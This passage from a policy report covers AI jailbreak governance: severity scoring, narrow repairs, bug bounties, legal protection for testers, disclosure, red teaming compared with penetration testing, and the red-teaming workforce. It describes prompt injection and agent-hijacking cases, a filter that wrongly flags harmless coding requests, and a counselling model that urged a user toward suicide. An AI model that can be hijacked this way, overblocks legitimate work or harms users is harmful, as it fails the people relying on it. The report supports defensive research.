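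| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could therefore be valuable to a skilled hacker who would find it very hard to reproduce.

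If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the model produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if no quick repair exists, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another known weakness.

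Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored above zero because it would have given an attacker something valuable. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing would give an attacker nothing new and would score CJS-0.

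By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would apparently be CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything Fable 5 did. An official who thought the technique would also work on harder problems would score the capability gain above zero and go on to the other three axes. The scale would have given both sides a question they could test, though it would not have settled the dispute by itself.

A jailbreak's score needs a date because it can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. Capability gain tends to fall as other tools improve, while discoverability rises if the technique leaks.

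### Objections to the scale

The scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* considers Anthropic's four axes a reasonable start but warns against repeating the mistakes made with CVSS. Many organisations used a flaw's score to decide how soon to fix it, without checking whether attackers were exploiting it or could reach the affected system. A US federal directive has since replaced deadlines based on CVSS with a method that takes more account of context.

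The harm a jailbreak can do depends on context too. The same jailbreak might make a customer service chatbot say something embarrassing and let an agent that controls a company's servers do real damage. The draft scale gives both cases the same score. One score may be enough for a developer, which can't know every system its customers have built, to decide how urgently to repair the model. But each customer would have to work out its own risk, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't.

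The newsletter also objects to letting AI companies own a scale that rates failures in their own products. It would prefer an independent body to own it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, though a representative of Anthropic is also a founding member.

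The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the government to judge severity. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published four days before Fable 5's return was announced, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and decide what to disclose. The paper also rates severity on four axes. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth, "unlocks" measures how dangerous the content is, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft does not score depth separately.

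Under this proposal, the response would depend on the risk. The government might ask for a repair, restrict access to people with verified identities or, in the most extreme case, cut off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. With a standing process, the developer would no longer make the assessment, but the process would work only if officials tested the jailbreak before acting on it, and in June the order came a day after Jassy's call.

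### Why repairs are narrow and can be costly

A developer can respond to a jailbreak by retraining the model, adding or changing a filter, limiting who has access, or suspending accounts. Usually, none of these removes the whole class of failure. A filter learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples, and as CNAS explains, better examples make that boundary more accurate but never perfect. The model also keeps the ability that the jailbreak exposed, so people may still be able to reach it another way.

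Complete coverage is even harder because people can phrase the same request in endless ways. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof shows that a gap always exists, but not how hard it is to find, so a safeguard could still take an expert a year to break.

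The 99% figure for Fable 5's new filter measures only how well it stops the technique in Amazon's report. Even that technique may occasionally get through if an attacker keeps trying, though repeated blocks might alert the company. Anthropic also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

To stop techniques that nobody has reported yet, a developer has to block requests that merely resemble known techniques. In cybersecurity, many of those requests come from defenders. Anthropic's new filter flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which is roughly what Moussouris had predicted. Resilient Cyber gives a first-hand example in which using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks triggered the model's filters, and the product switched to Opus 4.8.

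An overcautious first repair may be sensible for a serious jailbreak if the developer keeps working on it. The developer can later retrain the filter to be less cautious, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter almost two months after launch.

Retesting has to include the original jailbreak, variations on it, and harmless requests. Anthropic has promised to share its new safeguards with the government after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

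### Paying people to report failures

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI started one in 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000 for security flaws in its software, but it did not pay for reports of harmful answers from its models. The company explains in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* that such problems are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Engineers can often trace a software flaw to a definite cause in the code and show that they have removed it, but they may never know whether they have fixed the cause of a jailbreak or only blocked one form of it.

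OpenAI still pays for software flaws and jailbreaks separately. In November 2026 it raised its rewards for software flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). These rewards don't cover jailbreaks. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for clear reports, loyalty and tests of new features can bring the total to $172,000. For medium, high and critical flaws, the midpoints of the reward ranges more than quadrupled on average.

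*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) announces a second programme, which covers abuse that may involve no ordinary software flaw. It accepts reports of hidden text that hijacks a user's agent and of ways to evade account bans, but it again excludes jailbreaks. A hijack has to work at least half the time. That rule makes reports easier to confirm but excludes some serious weaknesses. A hostile web page that hijacked one agent in five would not qualify, yet if a thousand agents read it, about 200 people would be affected.

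OpenAI runs private programmes for jailbreaks involving particular harms. *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026) offers $50,000, twice the earlier reward, for a universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions. The fixed questions partly solve the problem OpenAI described in 2023, because they give testers and the company a definite standard for success. The reward is higher than the base payment for most critical software flaws, so the $172,000 headline figure is a poor guide to how OpenAI values jailbreaks relative to software flaws.

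Applicants to OpenAI's biology programme have to describe their experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticised an earlier version for these restrictions and for covering a single model in one product over a short period. OpenAI has since made the programme continuous and extended it to newer models, but kept the application and the agreement. The post also complains that outsiders can't see which reports OpenAI accepts or why, so they can't tell whether it pays fairly.

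Researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through its programme on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. They don't have to join a private contest to do so.

### Legal protection for testers

Someone who tests a company's model without an invitation may break its terms of service, which commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards. The company can close the tester's account and might sue. In the United States, testers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and about copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone typing prompts into their own account, and that uncertainty alone can deter a researcher who has no lawyer.

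Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, ask major AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that followed accepted rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect people doing such research from losing their accounts. It could do this by letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a fair way to appeal.

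The main difficulty is that attackers can pretend to be researchers, and the two groups' prompts may look identical in the first hours. Independent vetting reduces this risk but excludes people without connections. Anyone can appeal, but an appeal helps only after the research has stopped. Longpre and colleagues consider companies' existing access programmes a poor substitute, because the company chooses who takes part and could favour researchers unlikely to embarrass it. OpenAI switched off account bans for the UK AI Security Institute's testers, a protection that an unknown graduate student would not get.

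A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors or change export law. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" in terms so broad that they also covered vulnerability reports and work on live attacks. She and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

### What to publish

Publication lets other people check a finding. In the Fable 5 dispute, independent experts with the report could have repeated Amazon's tests on several models within days. Publication also warns other developers whose models may share the weakness and puts pressure on a company that has ignored a private report. In conventional software security, researchers have long argued that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

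The argument for publishing failures is weaker for the exact wording of a jailbreak. When a software company publishes a flaw along with its repair, millions of users can install the repair. Only the developer can repair a hosted model, so publishing the wording gives most readers nothing they can use for defence, while an attacker can copy it in minutes. For an open-weight model, copies people have already downloaded stay vulnerable. Publicity also doesn't guarantee a repair, since the jailbreak that someone posted for DeepSeek-V3.2 still worked on its successor.

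Researchers can often publish the cause of a failure, the models affected, the test design and the success rate while giving the working prompts only to developers. CNAS similarly distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a prompt in its diffusion axis. Even a description of the technique can help a skilled attacker, so researchers have to consider how much work a reader would still need to do to carry out the attack. They may also wait to publish until the developer has repaired the model, though waiting indefinitely would let a slow developer keep the problem hidden.

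In private bounty programmes, the company decides whether to make a failure public. A tester who breaks OpenAI's biology safeguards may earn $50,000, but works under a non-disclosure agreement, so the public might not hear about the failure unless OpenAI discloses it.

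## How the work differs from penetration testing

Bug bounties, disclosure rules and severity scores came to AI from conventional computer security, where companies have for decades paid people to attack their systems. In a typical penetration test, a company and its testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, when, and by what means. The testers map those systems, scan them for weaknesses and work out which ones an attacker could use. They exploit some of these to show what harm an attacker could do, for example by opening a file they should not be able to access. Their report explains how to reproduce each flaw, how serious it is and how to repair it, and they often return later to check the repairs.

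A cyber red team uses many of the same skills as penetration testers, but it pursues a particular goal, as a real intruder would, and tests whether the defenders notice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) counts attempts to get into buildings and deceive staff as part of this work. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, considers cyber red teaming relatively mature and well understood, and AI red teaming "fuzzier".

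| | Penetration test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Named computers, networks and applications | A model, and the filters, account rules and monitoring around it |
| Cause of failure | Usually a specific mistake in code or settings | Something the model or a filter learned, or failed to learn, in training |
| Repeatability | The same steps usually work until someone changes the system | The same prompt may work on some attempts and fail on others |
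| Proof of success | Access that the tester should not have | A reply that a grader judges harmful, sometimes with a specialist's help |
| Repair | A change to code or settings, often a small one | Retraining or a new filter, which may miss variations and block harmless requests |
| Standards | Long-established testing guides and catalogues of flaws | Newer guides that are still changing, and no agreed way to compare safeguards |
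| Required knowledge | Networks, operating systems and programming | Model behaviour, statistics, language and the subject of the possible harm |

Safeguard testing and penetration testing overlap. Some software faults appear only now and then, and safeguard testers sometimes find ordinary bugs, such as the one that let text through after Anthropic's filter had signalled a stop. The two probably differ most in how testers prove they succeeded. At the 2024 red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, judges worked through the weekend to assess every report by hand. CSET says that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often still "deeply subjective".

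### A missing check and an inconsistent answer

A clinic's website might check that a patient has logged in before showing test results, but not that the results belong to that patient, so any patient can open anyone else's. A tester with two trial accounts can prove this in one attempt, and the same steps will work until someone changes the program. A programmer can add the missing check to the function that loads the results, perhaps in a line or two. The programmer can also search the code for other functions with the same flaw and write an automatic test that runs before each release.

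The clinic also has a chatbot, which should refer any question about changing a prescribed dose to a doctor. It does so when a patient words the question one way, but with another wording it recommends a new dose in three attempts out of ten. The tester needs a pharmacist to say whether the advice is dangerous or only repeats the leaflet in the box. Nobody can trace the failure to a faulty line of code, because the same parameters produce both the referral and the advice. The clinic can reword the system prompt, add a filter or ask the developer to retrain the model, but any of these may also change the chatbot's answers to other questions.

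Checking the repair also takes more work. Suppose the chatbot gives the right answer ten times in a row after the change. If it still failed 30% of the time, this would happen only about 3% of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028), so the repair has probably helped. But at 95% confidence, ten right answers can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. The tester therefore needs more attempts, as well as the varied wordings and harmless questions that any retest should include.

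Both kinds of flaw can occur in one system. If the clinic's chatbot can look up any patient's results, a visitor might persuade it to fetch a stranger's. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. David C notes that programmers can fix a classic confused deputy, but considers language models "inherently confusable". The clinic can still prevent this failure by giving the chatbot access only to the logged-in patient's results. This is the permission check the website lacked, and it works even if the visitor fools the model.

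Conventional security has also been slow to adopt available fixes. SQL injection, in which a database runs an attacker's text as a command, is nearly 30 years old. David C says it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults. He fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, and doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix.

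Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, proved that any finite set of guardrails has gaps, so NIST wants AI developers to stop assuming they can secure a system once and be done. Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, so that new attacks require more resources than attackers have. He says unknown flaws in conventional software have been hard to find and exploit, often requiring the resources of a state, whereas an attacker can phrase a request to a model in endless ways. This difference may be shrinking, since models such as Claude Fable 5 can now find software flaws.

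### The argument for a single discipline

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teaming should be a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. Six of the seven researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, three of them at its Software Engineering Institute, which published a standard guide to disclosing software flaws. They therefore know cybersecurity well and may be inclined to favour it.

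Sinha and colleagues argue that a chatbot or an agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. Attackers use whichever part is weakest, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software, isn't imitating a real attacker. Cyber red teams also have methods, tools and disclosure procedures that took decades to develop, and Sinha and colleagues think extending these would take less work than starting again. They point out that cyber red teaming has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected devices.

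The researchers use an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming to show how the two groups differ. They compared which stages of an exercise the papers mentioned. None of the AI papers reported planning before the exercise, scanning, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did.

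These results are better evidence about the literature than about practice. A paper on AI red teaming attacks an AI component almost by definition. Many such papers may also introduce a new attack rather than describe an exercise for a client, so there would have been no client to plan with. Companies' exercises can involve a lot of planning, as the UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI did. But a researcher who learned red teaming only from the AI papers would learn little about how to plan an exercise or test the software around a model.

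Cyber teams would also have to change. Sinha and colleagues name three properties that make AI failures unlike most software failures. AI works in areas that conventional software handles badly, such as language and images. It fails in ways that people don't predict, sometimes only in rare situations. The causes of its failures are often hard to find. They also recommend reporting AI flaws at two levels, as conventional security does with separate catalogues for types of weakness and for individual flaws in products. A class of jailbreak that nobody can fully prevent would get one entry, and each working version would get its own. A developer could then record that it had blocked one version without implying that it had blocked the whole class.

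### The case for separate institutions

Others think that AI failures differ in kind from software failures and need their own institutions. Some want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with different rules. Some also fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. An article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also describes AI red teaming as fundamentally different from traditional security work.

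Experts cited by CSET after the 2023 DEF CON contest thought that attacking a chatbot through prompts was closer to stress-testing software than to cyber red teaming. This could support the view that AI red teaming is a different activity, or the view that it has dropped too much of what made red teaming useful.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities don't, because attackers will take the easiest route through either. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and a secure system can include an insecure component if other controls contain it. A separate AI team could miss both.

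They also argue that AI is not the only technology with flaws that nobody can fully repair. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, exploits the way a processor predicts its next steps and starts them early. Manufacturers can't simply remove this prediction, because much of a processor's speed depends on it. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design, but too many networks depend on it for it to be replaced. In both cases engineers block the known attacks where they can, make other attacks harder and rely on several layers of defence, much as AI developers do with jailbreaks.

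Spectre is a good counterexample to the claim that conventional flaws can always be patched, but it answers only part of the objection. Engineers understand how Spectre works and can agree on whether an attack has read memory that should be off limits. Nobody can trace the cause of the clinic chatbot's advice as precisely, and two pharmacists might disagree about whether that advice was dangerous.

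The case for merging the fields is strongest for agents and prompt injection, where the harm usually comes through files, accounts and networks. It is weaker for a jailbreak that produces advice on weapons. The attacker doesn't need to break into a computer, and the danger depends on whether the advice would work, which a biologist or chemist can judge better than a network specialist. A combined team would still need both kinds of expertise, because putting the two groups in one department wouldn't by itself teach either the other's subject.

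### Testing the whole system and its setting

Majumdar and colleagues also want teams to test whole systems, but they define red teaming more broadly, as a way of questioning plans before anyone acts on them. They trace it to Prussian war games of the early 19th century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In their view, AI companies that attack a model they have already built miss much of the benefit. Majumdar and colleagues also object to treating the work as a hunt for clever ways to break a product.

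They propose red teaming at two main levels. The narrower one tests the model, and the broader one covers the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the clinic, a red team would begin by asking whether patients need a chatbot at all. During design it might ask whether patients would trust the answers too much, and at the data stage whether some groups of patients are underrepresented. In development and deployment it would examine software from outside suppliers and what happens when an update fails. Later it would check whether the chatbot's answers were getting worse and, when the clinic replaced the chatbot, who would delete the old conversations.

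A further level deals with risks that arise when people, AI agents and other systems interact. An agent that books appointments and another that orders medicine might each pass its own tests but cause trouble together. The team therefore needs lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers. Majumdar and colleagues also want the team to consider slower effects, such as changes in how people behave or work.

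The two papers disagree about what red teaming is for. Sinha and colleagues want testers to imitate an attacker as closely as possible. Majumdar and colleagues also want to find failures that involve no attacker, such as a patient who relies on the chatbot and puts off seeing a doctor. These failures could do more harm at a clinic than any jailbreak, and a team that only imitates attackers may never look for them.

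However, the broader version is harder to carry out. Majumdar and colleagues don't report a trial of their framework, so it's unclear how much more a team using it would find. A review that runs from the first idea to the deletion of the data overlaps with ordinary risk management, and it would be hard to say when the red team had finished. That could worsen the vagueness that Feffer and colleagues criticised. Majumdar and colleagues also acknowledge that cybersecurity practices may not transfer to AI, because models' responses are partly random and their effects depend on the people around them.

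### What transfers and what testers must learn anew

Threat models carry over from penetration testing almost unchanged, and Sinha and colleagues think AI researchers badly need them. They cite criticism that jailbreak researchers often leave the attacker undefined and pursue small gains in success rate without considering the resulting harm. Researchers may also fail to ask whether the attacker could have found the same information with a web search. Conventional threat modeling would include that question from the start, and the capability gain axis of Anthropic's severity scale now covers much the same question.

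Rules of engagement also carry over from penetration testing. They set the limits of an exercise, the testers' legal position, and the timetable for reporting and publishing. In Sinha and colleagues' division of duties, the organisation hosting the test defines its scope, protects people who test in good faith and lets them publish after a grace period, while the red team keeps to the agreed limits and discloses its findings responsibly. They also want the team to limit testers' exposure to disturbing material and offer support afterwards. For dangerous subjects, the rules should also settle who may read and store a successful answer, since the answer itself could be harmful.

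Disclosure practices from penetration testing are harder to apply to language models, because a flaw in one company's model may also exist in another's. In one case Sinha and colleagues describe, researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination might have prevented this, but only if Google had received the report and acted on it.

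Safeguard testers keep records as penetration testers do, but they also have to record the attempts that failed. A penetration tester can prove that a flaw exists by documenting the one route that worked. A safeguard tester needs the failed attempts to calculate a success rate, which is 30% if three of 10 attempts produce harmful replies but 0.03% if three of 10,000 do.

The statistics needed to interpret those numbers may be new to many penetration testers, who seldom have to estimate how often an attack succeeds. They also have to learn how models behave, including how much a reply depends on the rest of the context window. Someone used to tracing a fault through source code may be frustrated by a system that its creators can't fully explain.

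Language matters much more than in most conventional testing, because the wording of a request can determine whether the attack works. Majumdar and colleagues report that most testing of AI is still in English, and that most company employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law and ethics. Testers also need to know the subject of the harm, or work with someone who does. Sinha and colleagues suggest consulting chemists or virologists about weapons and psychologists or sociologists about psychological harm.

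AI specialists moving in the other direction have just as much to learn. Someone good at persuading a chatbot may know nothing about access rights or networks, which can determine how much damage a hijacked agent does.

### What MITRE ATLAS and OWASP now cover

MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, maintains two catalogues of attacks. ATT&CK covers conventional computer systems, and ATLAS covers systems that use AI. Both sort attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at a given point, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. ATLAS also lists countermeasures and case studies.

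MITRE's ATLAS catalogue grew from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 16 tactics and 101 techniques by May 2026. Much of the new material concerns language models and agents (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity, or how much evidence there is that a technique has worked. A team with little time can therefore start with the best-established threats and leave for later those that researchers have only shown to be feasible.

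In February 2026 MITRE also used ATLAS to map attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, and looked for techniques the attackers depended on. Cunningham and Dotter describe early playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. MITRE plans to connect these playbooks to Caldera, its tool for simulating intruders, so that cyber teams can run them alongside their usual tests.

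The two catalogues have begun to overlap. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) report that the October version of ATT&CK added techniques that target or use AI, and a case in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government systems. This lends some support to Sinha and colleagues' prediction that cybersecurity would absorb AI as it had absorbed earlier technologies.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its list of risks for applications built on language models. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* combines traditional adversarial testing with methods specific to AI. According to Resilient Cyber's summary, the guide covers the model, the process of deploying it and its interactions with the wider system. In November 2025, OWASP added an AI Testing Guide. It has 44 tests across the application, model, infrastructure and data, according to *owasp-ai-testing*, a set of instructions by the developer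 mastepanoski that lets AI agents carry out the tests.

Guidance like this lets a team see which attacks it hasn't tried and describe its findings in terms other teams use. But the clinic can't learn from a catalogue entry how often an attack would succeed against its own chatbot, or whether the chatbot's advice on doses is safe.

The shared vocabulary isn't settled either. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI that focuses on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev and the UK AI Security Institute's Xander Davies co-wrote it with others, so it draws on experience of both formal standards and jailbreaks.

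## Who develops the expertise

Testing safeguards takes knowledge of models, statistics, language and the field in which harm could occur, and no single profession teaches all of these. The first people to attack ChatGPT mostly learned by trying things and comparing results online. Companies and governments now recruit people for this work, and since autumn 2026 a few external testers have worked within the leading AI companies.

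### The first practitioners

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when companies had hardly any formal red teams for language models. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one for more names. The group included a penetration tester, a game designer, an artist, a machine learning engineer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Eight had PhDs, and two had a high-school education.

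Most of these red-teamers attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Many also worried about where the technology was going. One wanted to show people that OpenAI did not have its models under control, since a clever opponent could break them immediately. Others had career motives, including one who hoped to be hired to attack models.

One interviewee estimated that the core community was no more than a dozen people on Twitter, who built on each other's ideas like improvising actors. Professionals also learned from them. A member of one professional red team recalled starting with methods from academic research, then going back to "square one" and doing what Twitter users had been doing for months.

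The interviewees didn't agree on a name for the activity. Six called it prompt engineering and four called it red teaming, while others preferred alchemy or spellcasting. "Engineering" implies a plan, and most felt they didn't have one. One compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. They couldn't predict what a prompt would do, and a prompt that worked one day might fail after the next update. Most kept no orderly records, though many thought they should. As a result, they kept much of what they learned only in memory. NVIDIA, the chip company where Derczynski works, summarized the study in *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which describes the activity as artisanal. An experienced tester, for example, may sense from a model's replies that it is about to refuse.

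Inie and colleagues concluded that red teaming a language model is a manual, non-malicious team effort to find the model's limits. They reached this conclusion partly because they looked for people who shared their attacks openly, which would exclude most criminals, and were interested in manual work from the start. Of the twelve people they approached who were not men, only four agreed to take part. Software now does much of what the interviewees did by hand, so the study is better evidence of how the field began than of what testers do in 2026.

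### Where testers work

Testers now work under several arrangements, which affect what they can examine and what they can publish.

| Tester | Typical access | Main incentives | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Unreleased models, with and without safeguards | Salary, and an employer that wants to release its model | The employer decides |
| Government institute | Unreleased models and details of safeguards, by agreement with the developer | Public service, early access and research | Some findings go only to companies and governments |
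| Nonprofit testing released models | The same service as any customer | Its mission and reputation | Few, apart from terms of service and responsible disclosure |
| Contractor or hired specialist | Whatever the client provides | Fees and future work | A non-disclosure agreement, and often the client's approval |
| Independent tester | Public products, contests and bounty programmes | Curiosity, prizes, recognition and the chance of a job | Terms of service, and non-disclosure agreements in private programmes |

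A developer's own team can ask colleagues how a filter works and test a fix before anyone else sees it. NVIDIA has one red team for language models and another for AI systems more broadly. It postpones a release if the model does not perform well enough. According to NVIDIA, testing for security flaws typically requires people with a conventional security background, while testing for harmful content requires help from ethics staff, lawyers or other specialists.

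The UK AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation because it has no regulatory power. It employs roughly 100 people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, and that the institute keeps much of its research private.

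The institute has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. CAISI, its American counterpart, will receive about $10 million this year. The British total probably covers several years, so the annual gap is smaller than it looks, but the British institute is still larger and better funded.

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, illustrates how the work has changed. The institute wanted people who had trained, evaluated or otherwise researched language models, published at leading machine learning conferences and written clean research code. Red-teaming experience was an advantage but not a requirement, and it could be "against any kind of system". New staff might build software that attacks safeguards automatically, or design a test of whether monitors can spot someone developing a jailbreak over several conversations.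 The institute did not expect any one applicant to have every skill listed. Even so, a self-taught tester who was very good at breaking chatbots but couldn't program would probably have struggled to get the job.

Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a large technical allowance that the institute adds to the base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, about £21,600 a year at that level. AI companies can pay far more, and The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars. The institute offers other attractions, such as access to models before release, chances to publish and freedom from "product pressure". Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty", so the institute may have trouble keeping the expertise it develops.

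A nonprofit that tests a released model through its public service, as FAR.AI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, generally doesn't need the developer's permission to publish. But it can't switch off individual safeguards to find out which one is weak. Nonprofits that want to test a model before release have to accept the developer's terms, as contractors do.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the contracts that outside testers sign. Testers must keep what they learn confidential, including anything an unreleased model writes, and they need OpenAI's written approval to publish. Some of the sample terms let researchers publish non-commercial work based on the public version of a model without this approval. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor, though some decline, and the payment never depends on the result. This removes the most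 obvious conflict of interest, but a contractor may still worry about losing the next contract if its report embarrasses OpenAI.

OpenAI also hires subject specialists for single exercises. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had a panel of specialists try their own biology scenarios on a helpful-only version. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI doesn't count this as red teaming, because the exercise measures what a model can do rather than whether the safeguards work. But it requires the same knowledge, since someone has to judge whether a dangerous answer would be useful.

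### Competitions and certificates

Independent testers can get experience, and sometimes paid work, through competitions. In September 2024, Gray Swan opened its Arena, a public site where people win prizes for breaking AI models. Anyone patient with words could do well, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. About 15,000 people joined the community.

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan redesigned its contest site in October 2026 because companies now mostly deploy agents. It also launched its largest competition so far, on prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. A human must direct any contestant's AI agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

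Setting up an attack on an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, and that the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. He also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. Both statements may be true, but Gray Swan needs new contestants, which gives it a reason to describe the field as open to beginners.

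The new Arena offers practice challenges for beginners and awards training certificates, and Gray Swan invites top performers to join its paid testing work. Gray Swan also runs private competitions for AI companies, sometimes on models without safeguards. Participants in these are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. A newcomer can therefore move from public practice to confidential work without a degree or publication record.

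It is unclear how well a certificate or a high ranking predicts good work on a real exercise. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment in which 92 people tried to jailbreak models. Those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often, but people without specialist training also did well. A better test of the certificates would compare how many confirmed failures people with and without them find on the same paid exercise in the same amount of time. Rankings are hard to interpret because they depend on time spent as well as skill.

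Contests also test only part of the job, since the organisers choose the goal and decide what counts as success. Recent contests have concentrated on attacks against agents. In August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, launched a contest with $100,000 in prizes. *CrowdStrike launches AI security challenge with AWS* (Mitchell, 2026) describes it as a game about prompt injection. Someone who learned only from contests like these could become very good at hijacking agents and still be unable to tell whether a recipe for a toxin would work.

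### Missing languages and subjects

The institute's job advertisement mentions neither foreign languages nor subjects such as biology. The institute can make up for this by pairing red-teamers with specialists, as it did when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. Smaller teams often have no specialist to ask, and the prompt collections many of them reuse have similar gaps.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues review earlier research showing that institutions in richer countries created most such prompt collections, and that most of the prompts are in English. Even within English, testers who write every prompt in the standard dialect can miss biases against speakers of other dialects. In one study cited in the review, language models associated speakers of African American English with worse stereotypes, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American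 English.

Hiring speakers of more languages would help, but only if they can influence the test. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that companies often consult users or advocacy groups without giving them any say over the decisions that follow. A Welsh speaker who only translates an English list of harmful requests can show whether the model refuses them in Welsh. They would need to help write the list to find problems that an English-speaking team would never think of.

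### The cost of reading harmful material

Testers spend their working days trying to produce material that most people would avoid, and they can also come across it without warning. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues told a counselling model about some ordinary problems, and the model replied that the person should probably commit suicide.

Drawing on earlier research, Majumdar and colleagues report that both exposure to harmful content and the habit of thinking like an attacker can affect testers psychologically, reducing their wellbeing and productivity. Filtering what testers read would not remove the need to think like an attacker. To test whether a model would help someone abuse a child, for example, a tester has to imagine what an abuser would ask.

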